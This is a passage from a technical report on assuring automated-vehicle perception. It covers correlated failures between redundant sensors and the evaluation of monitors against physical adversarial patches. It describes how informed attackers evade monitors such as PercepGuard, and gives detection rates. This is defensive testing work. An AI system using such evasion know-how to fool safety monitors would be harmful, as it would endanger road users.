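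Mobileye, where Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work, has built its self-driving system with two separate channels. One uses only cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and each produces its own description of the surroundings. The more common design merges all the sensors early, which may give a better single description but leaves no second one to compare it with.

The physical argument for separating the channels is good. Darkness affects a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light, and a metal plate on the road can cause errors in a radar but shouldn't affect a camera. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow some dependence between the channels, with a joint failure probability of up to c times the product pA pB, for some modest constant c.

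However, we have to measure c to know whether it is modest, and this condition is harder to meet when failures are rarer. At one failure in 32,000 per channel, a correlation of 0.1 makes c about 3,200, and even a correlation of 0.00003 doubles the joint failure rate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar case for separate channels but simply squares the failure probability because it treats the channels as independent. Its example failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ gives a joint probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a correlation of 0.01 would make that about 500 times higher.

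### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before self-driving cars. Some safety-critical systems run several programs written by different teams to the same specification, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write such programs, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were not allowed to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

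The researchers then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

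Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake in reasoning. For example, several students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. The students made this mistake independently because they found the same part of the problem difficult.

Redundancy still helped in the experiment. From the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about 700 for an average single program, a 19-fold improvement. However, someone who assumed the programs failed independently would have predicted about one failure in a million, underestimating the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

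### Varying difficulty

A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee had published a theory that explains such results. Let θ(x) be the probability that a channel fails on object x. Even if two channels fail independently on each particular object, the probability that both fail on an object picked at random is

pAB = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all objects. The variance is positive unless every object is equally difficult, so the channels fail together more often than the simple product predicts.

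In an invented example, 90 per cent of objects are easy and each channel misses them 0.1 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent are hard, and each channel misses 9.1 per cent of them. The overall miss rate is 1 per cent for each channel, but the joint miss rate is

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.0008

which is eight times the product. No fault in either channel causes this, and neither channel influences the other. They only find the same objects hard.

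Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the theory to channels built by different methods, which may find different things difficult:

pAB = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance can be negative. If the camera finds one-tenth of the objects hard and the lidar finds a different tenth hard, with the same invented miss rates as before, the joint miss rate is about 0.00002, a fifth of what independence would give. A developer who chooses sensors with opposite weaknesses may therefore do better than independence. The theory doesn't determine the sign of the covariance for a particular camera and lidar.

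### Cameras and lidars on the same objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings. They recorded whether each detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages using the joint failure formula.

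| Distance | Found by both | Found by one | Found by neither | Neither, if independent | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The two detectors missed many of the same objects even though they used different sensors and different networks. The correlation rises with distance, as expected, because a distant object produces fewer lidar points and covers fewer pixels. But it is above zero within each distance band, so distance can't be the only cause. Both detectors missed 37.1 per cent of pedestrians and 46 per cent of bicycles, compared with 23 per cent of cars.

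Comparing these two detectors would work much better close to the car. The comparison would flag about 82 per cent of the objects within 10 metres that at least one detector missed, but only 28 per cent of those beyond 50 metres. It would also raise an alarm about nearly a quarter of all nearby objects, so a real monitor would have to be more selective and would catch fewer of the missed objects.

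These figures overstate the danger in some ways. Cao and colleagues judged each frame separately, and detectors that both missed an object in one frame may have found it in the next. Their matching rule also counts a badly placed box as a miss. A sideways error of about 0.4 metres is enough to count as a miss for a pedestrian's box 0.7 metres wide. Better detectors would lower the percentages, although the differences between object types persisted when the researchers used weaker camera detectors. The results don't show how often both channels miss a nearby pedestrian until it is too late to brake, which is the number a safety case needs.

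### Networks trained separately

Some causes of shared error are easier to separate in a laboratory. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. They varied whether the two networks had the same training data, architecture and method of setting initial weights.

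Changing the networks' architecture or initial weights made almost no difference to the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.71 either way. Training the networks on separate data lowered it to about 0.58. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation fell from about 0.74 to 0.65.

The networks trained on separate data had less correlated errors, but they were also less accurate. By the joint failure formula, both networks misread about 6.5 per cent of the letters whether they shared training data or not. On the photographs, joint failures rose from about 22 to 26 per cent with separate data. A developer who reported only the correlation would have wrongly claimed an improvement.

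Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the pictures of letters by how certain the networks were. For the most certain answers, the correlation was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. For the least certain, it was between about 0.25 and 0.45. Some of the confident errors may be mistakes in the labels, since two good networks would both appear wrong on a mislabelled letter. Either way, requiring both channels to be confident before trusting their agreement wouldn't remove the shared errors.

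Using different views of the same object reduced shared errors more. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average error correlation of 0.24. All five were wrong at once about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent if their errors had been independent. The images were simplified, and the researchers caution that the results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidars and radars.

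*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured the overlap between seven object detectors on images from the CARLA simulator. Its score is the average share of objects in an image, including falsely reported ones, that at least one model gets right. No voting rule can exceed this score, because voting can't recover an object that every model gets wrong.

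FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, had the highest score of the 21 possible pairs, at 0.929. Pairs from the YOLO family, which have similar designs, scored about 0.85. This supports the advice to mix architectures, but the lowest score, 0.842, was for SSD and YOLOv5n, which come from different families, so design is a rough guide at best. A model that reports many false objects of its own can also raise the score, because those objects increase the total and no other model shares the error. For a safety case, it is better to count misses separately.

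### Large general-purpose models

Some developers now use large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, as a second opinion on a robot's perception. *FailBench* (2026) tested how well 13 of these models judge whether a robot has completed its task. For each pair, it divided the number of samples both models got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average was 0.28, which suggests that the models make fairly different errors. Even so, combining the best three raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78, and all eleven models that didn't answer "failure" almost every time got the same 59 samples wrong.

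An overlap of 0.28 is hard to interpret without the error rates. Chance alone would produce that overlap between two models that are each wrong 44 per cent of the time, but would produce less than 0.04 if each were wrong 7 per cent of the time.

*FinGREAT* (2026) compares two strong, equally accurate models, although on financial text rather than images. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different companies, shared 27 of the 43 errors that either made on 483 passages. That works out to 35 errors each and a correlation of about 0.75. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three. The passages may have been ambiguous, but the study doesn't identify the cause. Whatever the cause, buying models from two vendors doesn't guarantee independent errors.

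Asking one model several times provides even less independence. In *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, Mousist (2026) built a monitor for a model that estimates how much of a satellite image shows clouds, water, ice and so on. The monitor asks for the estimates in six wordings and raises an alarm if the answers disagree more than usual over time.

Mousist then added stripes of increasing strength to the images. For ice and snow, the average error rose from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points and the monitor raised an alarm. For clouds, it rose from 12.8 to 15 points without an alarm. The monitor uses only the differences between the six answers, so an error that shifts all six equally cancels out, as the shared distance error did for two sensors on one roof rack. Mousist notes the same weakness in earlier methods that compare repeated answers. The monitor also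 learns how much disagreement is normal from clean images, so it doesn't treat errors already present in them as a change, such as the average error of 18 points for land.

### Estimating reliability without labels

Labelling is slow and expensive, so it would help if engineers could estimate sensor reliability from the agreement between sensors alone. Berk, Straub and colleagues have studied this. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) lists two of their papers, one on using redundancy to analyse reliability and one on whether such an assessment needs a reference truth.

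A simple version of the idea comes from ecology, where researchers use it to count animals that they never catch. If two sensors miss objects independently, then

missed by both ≈ (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

The quantities on the right of the formula can be measured without labels if the sensors report no false objects. The formula can be checked against data from Cao and colleagues, for which the true answer is known. In their data, 8.6 per cent of objects were found only by the camera, 22.4 per cent only by the lidar, and 37.8 per cent by both. The formula estimates that both sensors missed 8.6 × 22.4 / 37.8, or about 5 per cent. The true figure was 31.2 per cent, about six times as high.

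With three sensors, each possible object produces one of eight detection patterns. The shares of the patterns add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. These are just enough to work out what share of the possible objects are real, plus a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each sensor. A correlation between the sensors' errors would be an eighth unknown, so engineers have to assume its value, add more channels or label a sample.

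### Counting joint failures by condition

A test team can measure shared errors directly by running both channels on the same objects at the same time. Separate tests of each channel give pA and pB but not pAB. The team first defines a failure, such as a channel not reporting an object before the car has to brake. As with persistent misses, the team counts each object once, however many frames it appears in.

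The labels have to come from an independent reference, or joint misses may disappear from the data. In the nuScenes figures above, leaving out the objects that neither detector found would change the correlation from 0.40 to −0.26. Each detector would then seem to find every object the other missed.

The team then counts failures separately for each condition. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Objects | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by both | Both, if independent | Correlation (95% interval) |
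|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 40 | 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 (0 to 0.11) |
| Rain at night | 2,000 | 160 | 200 | 58 | 16 | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 60 | 6 | 0.23 (0.18 to 0.28) |

If the two channels failed independently, we would expect six joint misses across the whole test. Both channels do worse in rain at night, and allowing for this raises the expected number to 16.5, the sum of the two rows in the table above. There were actually 60, so the weather and darkness explain only a small part of the excess. The team should look at the 58 recordings from rainy nights for a further cause, such as dark clothing or a gap in the training data.

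The overall joint miss rate of 0.6 per cent combines a rate of 0.025 per cent on clear days with a rate more than 100 times higher, 2.9 per cent, in rain at night. A car that drives mostly at night in a wet city therefore has a much higher risk than the overall rate indicates.

For the interval, Gottschalk and colleagues use Fisher's standard formula, which would give 0.21 to 0.25 for the bottom row. That is too narrow, because the formula assumes roughly bell-shaped data and failures are rare yes-or-no events. Resampling works better. The team draws 10,000 objects at random from its own sample, allowing repeats, recalculates the correlation, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results run from about 0.18 to 0.28. If many objects come from the same street on the same evening, the team should resample whole scenes instead, which usually widens the interval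 further.

Resampling is also unreliable when very few joint failures occur. Two observed joint misses on a clear day are compatible with a true average of about seven, which gives the upper limit of 0.11. The team should also record how many joint failures the comparison would have missed, because it still raises an alarm when the two outputs are different wrong classes.

A fairly small sample can reveal a high correlation between two channels' errors, but showing that the correlation is low enough to support a very low joint failure rate takes far more data. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many observations it would take to show that two channels are nearly independent when they really are. Supporting a joint failure rate of one in a billion would take roughly three billion observations, about as many as testing the two channels together would require.

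## Testing monitors against physical adversarial patches

The errors in the earlier tests were accidental, but an attacker can cause the same kinds of error on purpose. A physical adversarial patch is a pattern that someone prints, displays or projects onto an object so that a neural network misses the object or misclassifies it. The attacker doesn't need access to the car's computers, because the car's camera captures the pattern and passes it to the network. Some attacks mislead several sensors at once, which causes a shared error.

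For accidental errors, monitor coverage is an average over the objects a car happens to meet. An attacker can look for the errors that the monitor misses and cause only those. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of accidental wrong labels may therefore catch a much smaller share of deliberate ones. An assessor needs results for attackers who know how the monitor works and try not to set it off.

### Patches that are present from first sight

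The table uses invented data to show what a detector might report during three attacks. The real object in the second and third rows is a car.

| Attack | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Frame 6 | Check for sudden changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake car inserted into one frame | nothing | nothing | nothing | car | nothing | nothing | Alarm |
| Label changed midway | car | car | car | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | Alarm |
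| Patch on the car from first sight | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | No alarm |

In the third row, the patch was already on the car when the car came into view, so the monitor never received a correct label to compare with the false one. A real pedestrian could have produced the same sequence of labels.

Patches don't always work this steadily. A distant patch covers only a few pixels, and its appearance changes with the light and viewing angle, so the detector may switch between the right and wrong labels. A temporal check can then catch the attack, but only because the attacker made a poor patch, and a safety case can't depend on that.

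### Tests that begin with clean frames

Several published defences do well against the first two attacks in the table, but their results are not evidence about the third. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a check for fake objects that an attacker creates by sending false laser returns to a lidar. A network uses the previous 20 frames to predict what should occupy each part of the road now. If the detector reports a car where the network predicted empty road, the check raises an alarm.

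You et al. inserted one fake object, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car, into each of 362 frames. Their check caught about 98 per cent of the fake cars that fooled the detector, but only 57 or 47 per cent of the fake pedestrians, depending on which of two detectors they used. Each fake object appeared in only one frame, so it had no history. They left attacks lasting several frames to later work. They also expect their check to fail if an object placed on the road consistently hides something as the car approaches.

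*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) presents HUDSON, a system that describes the perception output from seven successive frames in text and asks a large language model whether the scene is consistent and what the car should do. In the simulated attacks, the first four frames were correct and the attacker altered the last three. With GPT-4, HUDSON detected all 700 attacks that changed an object's class.

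Judging by the model's explanations, much of that result depended on the clean frames. In 449 of the 700 cases it cited a sudden change, which a patch already present when the object first came into view would not cause. In the other 251 it cited something implausible about the scene, such as a stop sign moving along the road, which it might still detect without any clean frames. Song and colleagues also found that HUDSON made fewer safe decisions when given fewer clean frames.

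HUDSON wrongly flagged 7 of 100 ordinary scenes as inconsistent, five of them because the road around the car was empty. GPT-4 took 11.8 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 160 metres in that time. A faster model would shorten the delay but would not supply the missing clean frames.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent detector that compares images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. It covers blurred images, electromagnetic interference and fake objects that an attacker adds to the digital image. A pattern on a real object is different because every camera records it from its own position and it is still there a moment later. Sahu and colleagues accept that stronger, informed attacks on such detectors are possible but suggest that these attacks may take too much computation for a real-time system. That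 argument is weaker for a printed patch, which an attacker can prepare in advance.

### How PercepGuard works

PercepGuard is better suited to lasting patches because, like Fixy, it judges an object by how others of its class behave. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, which is designed to detect attacks that change an object's class. It examines only the box that the detector draws around the object in each frame, not the camera image.

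Each box b consists of four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, updates its summary g whenever a new box arrives:

gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁)

A final layer of the network converts the summary into a score for each class. The highest-scoring class, c′, is the network's prediction for the object, based only on how its box looks and moves. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard compares c′ with the detector's class c and raises an alarm if they differ.

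The network learns from labelled recordings how each class's boxes usually look and move. A pedestrian's box is normally tall and narrow, and it drifts towards the edge of the image as the car drives past. A box around a car ahead is wider and tends to stay near the centre. If a patch makes the detector label that car "person" from the first frame onwards, its box still looks and moves like a car's, so c′ is "car" and the alarm goes off.

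Man and colleagues found that about five frames were enough for detection, which they give as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, the driving recordings they used, from the public BDD100K dataset, have only five frames a second, so five frames span 0.8 seconds. Bounding boxes change much less in 0.17 seconds, so an assessor should ask for the detection time at the actual car's frame rate.

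### From 99 per cent to 42, and back to 97

Most of the tests simulated a patch on a car that made a standard detector, YOLOv3, report a person. Patch sizes are in pixels, in a 416-by-416 image. The detection rate is the share of attacks that fooled the detector and then set off PercepGuard.

| Data | Attacker | Altered area | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings, boxes only | Doesn't know the defence | 20×20 to 60×60 | 99.6–100% |
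| Real recordings, boxes only | Knows the defence | 20×20 | 98.7% |
| Real recordings, boxes only | Knows the defence | 40×40 | 90.3% |
| Real recordings, boxes only | Knows the defence | 60×60 | 85.7% |
| Real recordings, boxes only | Knows the defence | Over half the image | 42.4% |
| Simulator, boxes and speeds | Knows the defence | 60×60 | 99.4% |
| Simulator, boxes and speeds | Knows the defence | Large areas of the scene | 96.9% |

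On the real recordings, PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary objects. An attacker who didn't know about PercepGuard almost never got past it. An attacker who knew about it could also distort the shape of the bounding box to resemble a person's, and succeeded more often with a larger patch.

The last two rows add two inputs, the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to the car. If the car is driving at 30 miles per hour and the box ahead stays the same size, the object in the box must also be moving at about 30 miles per hour, so it isn't a person on foot. Without the speeds, the boxes could look the same if the car had stopped and someone were standing in front of it. With the speeds, the false label has to agree with the box's shape, its movement and the car's own motion, and a patch on another vehicle can't change either vehicle's speed.

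The rise from 85.7 to 99.4 per cent isn't an exact measure of the benefit of adding speeds, because the first figure comes from real recordings with five classes and the second from a simulator with three. The false alarm rate was also higher in the simulator, at 8 per cent, and adding speeds didn't lower it. The paper's summary therefore combines results from different tests when it reports 99 per cent detection of informed attacks and 5 per cent false alarms.

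Simulated attacks that also falsified other sensors give better evidence for the explanation. When the attacker could falsify the lidar's measurement of relative speed, detection fell only slightly, to 97.9 per cent, because the network can infer relative speed from the changing size of the box. Detection fell to 85.3 per cent when the attacker could falsify the car's own speed instead, and to 72.7 per cent when the attacker could falsify both, which indicates that an extra input helps only if the attacker cannot falsify it too.

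### The physical trials

Man and colleagues then mounted a screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a second vehicle with a dashboard camera. In other trials they used a projector. They drove in a car park by day and night and on a campus street at night. They counted an attack as effective if the detector gave the false label for three frames in a row. PercepGuard, using the second vehicle's speed, detected 43 of 45 attacks.

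Both misses occurred when the screen showed ordinary pictures of people and the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour. A person can walk at that speed, so the false label was consistent with everything PercepGuard checked. The researchers point out that a human driver could handle situations at such low speeds, but a driverless car has no one to do so.

With 43 detections in 45 trials, the true detection rate could be from about 85 to 99.5 per cent. The evidence on informed attackers is weaker still. PercepGuard detected all of their physical attacks, but the published percentages suggest that there were only about six among the 45 trials. A monitor that missed 39 per cent of such attacks on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of detecting all six. The physical patches also matched only the smallest size in the simulations, at which PercepGuard detected nearly 99 per cent of informed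 attacks.

The trials covered a vehicle that appeared to be a person or a stop sign, an error that might make a car brake for no reason. They didn't cover the more dangerous case of a pedestrian who appears to be something harmless. If a patch makes an object disappear from the object list, PercepGuard has no box to examine for it, and its designers state that it doesn't apply to such attacks.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) also tested PercepGuard, using 147 attacked sequences that the group built from the same public recordings, and measured an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1. The rates that Man and colleagues reported would give an F1 of about 0.97 on a test with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary sequences. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because Feng, Li and colleagues were comparing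 PercepGuard with their own defence and found the sequences hard to construct. But a gap this large is a good reason for an assessor to repeat the test on the actual system.

### Checking parts, attributes and reactions

If a monitor also checks an object's parts, a false label must be consistent with more evidence. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) uses pose estimation to locate the parts of an object, such as a person's limbs. It matches those parts with the reported objects, and a recurrent network checks that they keep behaving consistently over time. To pass this check, a truck that the perception system reports as a person would need parts that look and move like a person's. VOGUES detected 96.78 per cent of attacks on average, with a false alarm rate of 3.29 per cent.

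Muller and colleagues report that informed attackers needed changes to the image 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. This is encouraging, but it measures the effort an attack takes, not how often the monitor detects one. A safety case that relied on it would have to show that nobody could produce such strong changes on a real road.

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that combines objects' fixed and changing physical attributes with the relations between objects. The method represents the scene as a graph over space and time, then looks for the set of classes that best fits all the evidence, so it can correct a wrong class as well as detect it. Yu and colleagues tested it on datasets and in real driving, and describe it as resilient to informed attackers. To judge that claim, an assessor would need to know the detection rate against those attackers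 and what they could change.

The defence by Feng and colleagues works on single images, so it doesn't need a clean frame or a change over time. It looks for places where the detector found signs of an object too weak to report. It then inserts a small test pattern nearby in the digital image and runs the detector again. One type of pattern is a picture of an object whose detection is easily disturbed, such as a zebra, and the defence raises an alarm if the detector fails to find it. The other type counteracts the patch, and the defence raises an alarm if a hidden object reappears. It can therefore detect some attacks that hide an object, for which PercepGuard has no track.

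Attackers who knew about this defence evaded the first type in 338 of 488 images and the second type in 228 when the test pattern and its position never changed. They evaded neither type in any image when the defence chose at random between two positions and, for the first type, also among three pictures. The attackers spent weeks of computing time on these attempts, so the result is strong, but it shows only that these particular attackers failed. The test also used separate images rather than a car's whole approach to an object.

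| Defence | What it checks | Evidence about informed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 | Whether a lidar object has a history | Fake objects in single frames only |
| HUDSON | Whether a written scene description is consistent | Attacks that began after four clean frames |
| AD² | Agreement between cameras and successive images | Argument that such attacks may be infeasible in real time |
| PercepGuard | Whether a box moves like its class | 42–99% detected, depending on the altered area and the inputs |
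| VOGUES | Whether an object has the right parts | Changes 30 times stronger needed |
| PhySense | Physical attributes and relations between objects | Described as resilient |
| Inserted test patterns | How the detector reacts to a known pattern | Fixed patterns often evaded, random ones never in 488 images |

These results concern missing objects, fake objects and wrong classes, but an attack can also shift the boxes slightly. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes with such an attack.

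### A test plan for the assessor

The test team should first write down what the attacker knows and can change. PercepGuard's detection rate fell from 85.7 to 42.4 per cent when an informed attacker could alter over half the image instead of a patch, so a detection rate is hard to interpret unless these limits are reported with it. The team should have access to the monitor's code, thresholds and list of inputs, and people who didn't design the monitor should run the attacks. They should also record how long they spent, because a short, unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence of safety.

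A monitor's detection rate covers only attacks that fooled the detector, so the team should also report the share of all attempts that both fooled the detector and escaped the monitor. With the 60×60 patch, informed attackers fooled the detector in 87.6 per cent of attempts, and PercepGuard missed 14.33 per cent of those, so about 12.6 per cent of all attempts succeeded (0.876 × 0.1433). If trying to avoid the monitor makes a patch less effective against the detector, this figure will reflect it.

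Each trial should cover a whole approach. The patch should be in place before the object comes into view, and recording should continue until it is too late to brake. The team then counts approaches instead of frames and separates persistent errors from transient ones. The following results are invented.

| Effect of the patch on the detector | Approaches | Alarm in time | Alarm late or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
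| No effect | 20 | – | – |
| Wrong label for part of the approach | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Wrong label throughout | 25 | 12 | 13 |

The monitor raised an alarm in time on 26 of the 40 approaches where the patch had an effect (65 per cent). Its coverage of the persistent errors alone was only 48 per cent. Counting the 20 harmless approaches as successes would raise the overall figure to 77 per cent.

Simulated attacks can cover many more cases than physical ones, but some trials have to take place on a closed track with the car's own cameras. These track trials should include walking pace, where PercepGuard failed, as well as normal driving speeds and a range of lighting and approach angles. They should also include patches that hide a pedestrian or make one look like something harmless. The team should repeat some runs with a blank panel in place of the patch. If the monitor also raises an alarm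 at the blank panel, it may be reacting to an unusual object rather than to the false label.

Testers need to measure false alarms on the roads where the car will drive, with the same software and thresholds as in the attack tests. When Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard in the simulator and tested it on real recordings, the false alarm rate rose to 17 per cent. They also warn against training it on American roads and then using it in Britain without further adjustment.

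Even a 5 per cent false alarm rate would cause frequent alarms on a busy street. The BDD100K recordings contain about 130,000 tracked objects in 1,600 clips of 40 seconds, or roughly 81 per clip. If the 5 per cent rate applied to all of them, PercepGuard would raise about four false alarms every 40 seconds. A developer might respond by ignoring objects far from the car's path or by raising the alarm threshold, but would then have to repeat the attack tests, because either change could let more attacks through.

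The assessor should also look for published attack tests on the commercial perception system being assessed. The tests of PercepGuard, 3D-TC2, HUDSON and AD² used publicly available detectors or driving simulators. A production car may have more sensors, different networks and a different tracker, so its detection rate could be higher or lower. If nobody has published a test of that system, the developer has to supply test results, along with the software version and the number of approaches for each type of attack.

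## Choosing evidence that can contradict a consistent error

Better tests can show how many persistent errors a monitor misses, but they can't give it the data it lacks. If an error gives the monitor the same inputs as a correctly perceived scene would, the monitor needs an independent reference to detect it. Candidates include raw lidar points and data from a pedestrian's phone. An assessor should check whether each one bypasses the component being monitored, whether it fails under different conditions from that component, and how many false alarms it causes.

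*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check for a bypass by representing a car's software as a graph in which each arrow carries data, and possibly faults, from one function to the next. A tracker is downstream of the object detector, so it inherits the detector's misses. Software that cleans up the lidar points before detection is upstream, and a fault there can affect both the detector and any check that reads the same points. A lane detector counts as independent because neither it nor the object detector uses the other's output.

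The lane detector and the object detector may read the same camera, so a low sun can blind both. A graph of how faults travel through the software does not show such physical conditions, so the assessor has to consider them separately.

The evidence must also arrive in time. If a car travels at speed v and brakes at a m/s², evidence about an object at distance d can prevent a collision only if

d ≥ v · t + v² / 2a

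where t is the time the evidence takes to arrive plus the time the car takes to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car at 14 metres per second (50 kilometres an hour) can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 14 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is in plain view from 42 metres, the remaining 28 metres allow two seconds for everything else. Evidence that takes longer can only help engineers correct the system afterwards.

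### Second cameras and trackers

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to find missed objects without labels. It used two kinds of disagreement to look for cars that a camera detector had missed. For the temporal cue, a tracker followed each detected car through the next images, and a tracked car with no matching detection became a suspected miss. For the stereo cue, software moved the detections from the right-hand camera to their expected places in the left-hand image and looked for any that had no match there.

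Many mismatches were tracking errors or false detections, so a classifier judged each suspected miss from features such as its size, position and overlap with other boxes. The researchers trained the system on images from a video game and tested it on real KITTI recordings. With the best of three detectors, it reached an average precision of 0.94 for the temporal cue and 0.88 for the stereo cue, compared with 0.87 and 0.81 from treating every mismatch as a miss.

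The two cues found largely different errors. On KITTI, the temporal cue flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo cue flagged 1,509, with only 493 in common. A second kind of evidence can therefore reveal many more errors, even when it comes from the same pair of cameras.

These scores cover only the misses that a cue had flagged. A car that the detector missed in every image produced no mismatch, so it couldn't lower the score. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't find such errors, and Kang and colleagues' later flicker assertion has the same limit. Other researchers have since tried to catch these errors by searching the raw range data without the detector, or by looking inside the detector for signs of a miss.

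### Raw range data

A lidar point well above the road surface usually means that something solid is there, whatever the object detector reports. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact in a simple safety layer that checks a complex neural detector. A geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering removes the ground points and groups the rest into obstacles. If it finds an obstacle that the neural detector missed and that the car could hit, the safety layer stops the car.

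The algorithm doesn't learn from examples, so engineers can work out what it is certain to detect. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) derived the rule that the safety layer uses. An obstacle at distance x is certain to be detected if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers an obstacle 0.5 metres high up to 40 metres away, and one 0.3 metres high up to 20 metres. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, it can stop within those distances from about 74 and 49 kilometres an hour. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover a person lying in the road would have to accept the lower speed.

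The geometric check is well suited to persistent misses because it doesn't depend on what the neural network has learned to recognise. A neural detector may not recognise an overturned lorry, but the lorry still reflects laser light. Bansal, Kim and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the vehicle failed to detect a truck, a crash cushion or a white semi-trailer in its path. The fourth was the Tempe crash. In simulation, the safety layer tolerated misses that the researchers deliberately introduced.

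The guarantee holds only while the lidar works as the model assumes. Fog and very dark surfaces can weaken the returns, and if the neural detector uses the same lidar, both the detector and the check may miss the object. The check also can't detect a consistent misclassification. Bansal, Kim and colleagues deliberately left out classification because a car can avoid a collision by staying out of all occupied space without knowing what occupies it. If the object list contains a lamp post where a pedestrian is standing, the lidar points confirm only that something is there. Ferreira and colleagues note that simple external sensors suit tasks with a geometric component but can't adequately check pure classification.

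The harm from false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. Buerkle and colleagues' lidar grid raised few in simulation. In *Perception Simplex*, the only response to an alarm is a full stop, which *Synergistic Simplex* says can seriously degrade driving even when the neural network has made no mistake. The design in *Synergistic Simplex* first sends the safety limits to the planning software for a new plan, and overrides the planner only if that plan also breaks the limits.

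It also lets the safety layer use lane boundaries from a neural network, which safety standards normally forbid. This improves the driving but makes the reference less separate from the rest of the software. The paper proves that the original guarantee still holds under stated conditions, which an assessor would have to confirm in the actual car.

### The detector's internal activations

A neural network computes many intermediate values, called activations, before it produces its list of objects. A pedestrian missing from the list may still have affected the activations. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses them to predict when a lidar detector called CenterPoint has missed something.

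TRIM uses the activations at up to three points in the network. Each point has 128 or 256 channels, and each channel is a map of the surroundings that responds to different patterns. TRIM reduces each channel to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives 3,200 numbers per frame if it uses all three points. A small second network takes the numbers from the last four frames, which cover 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability of a miss in the current frame.

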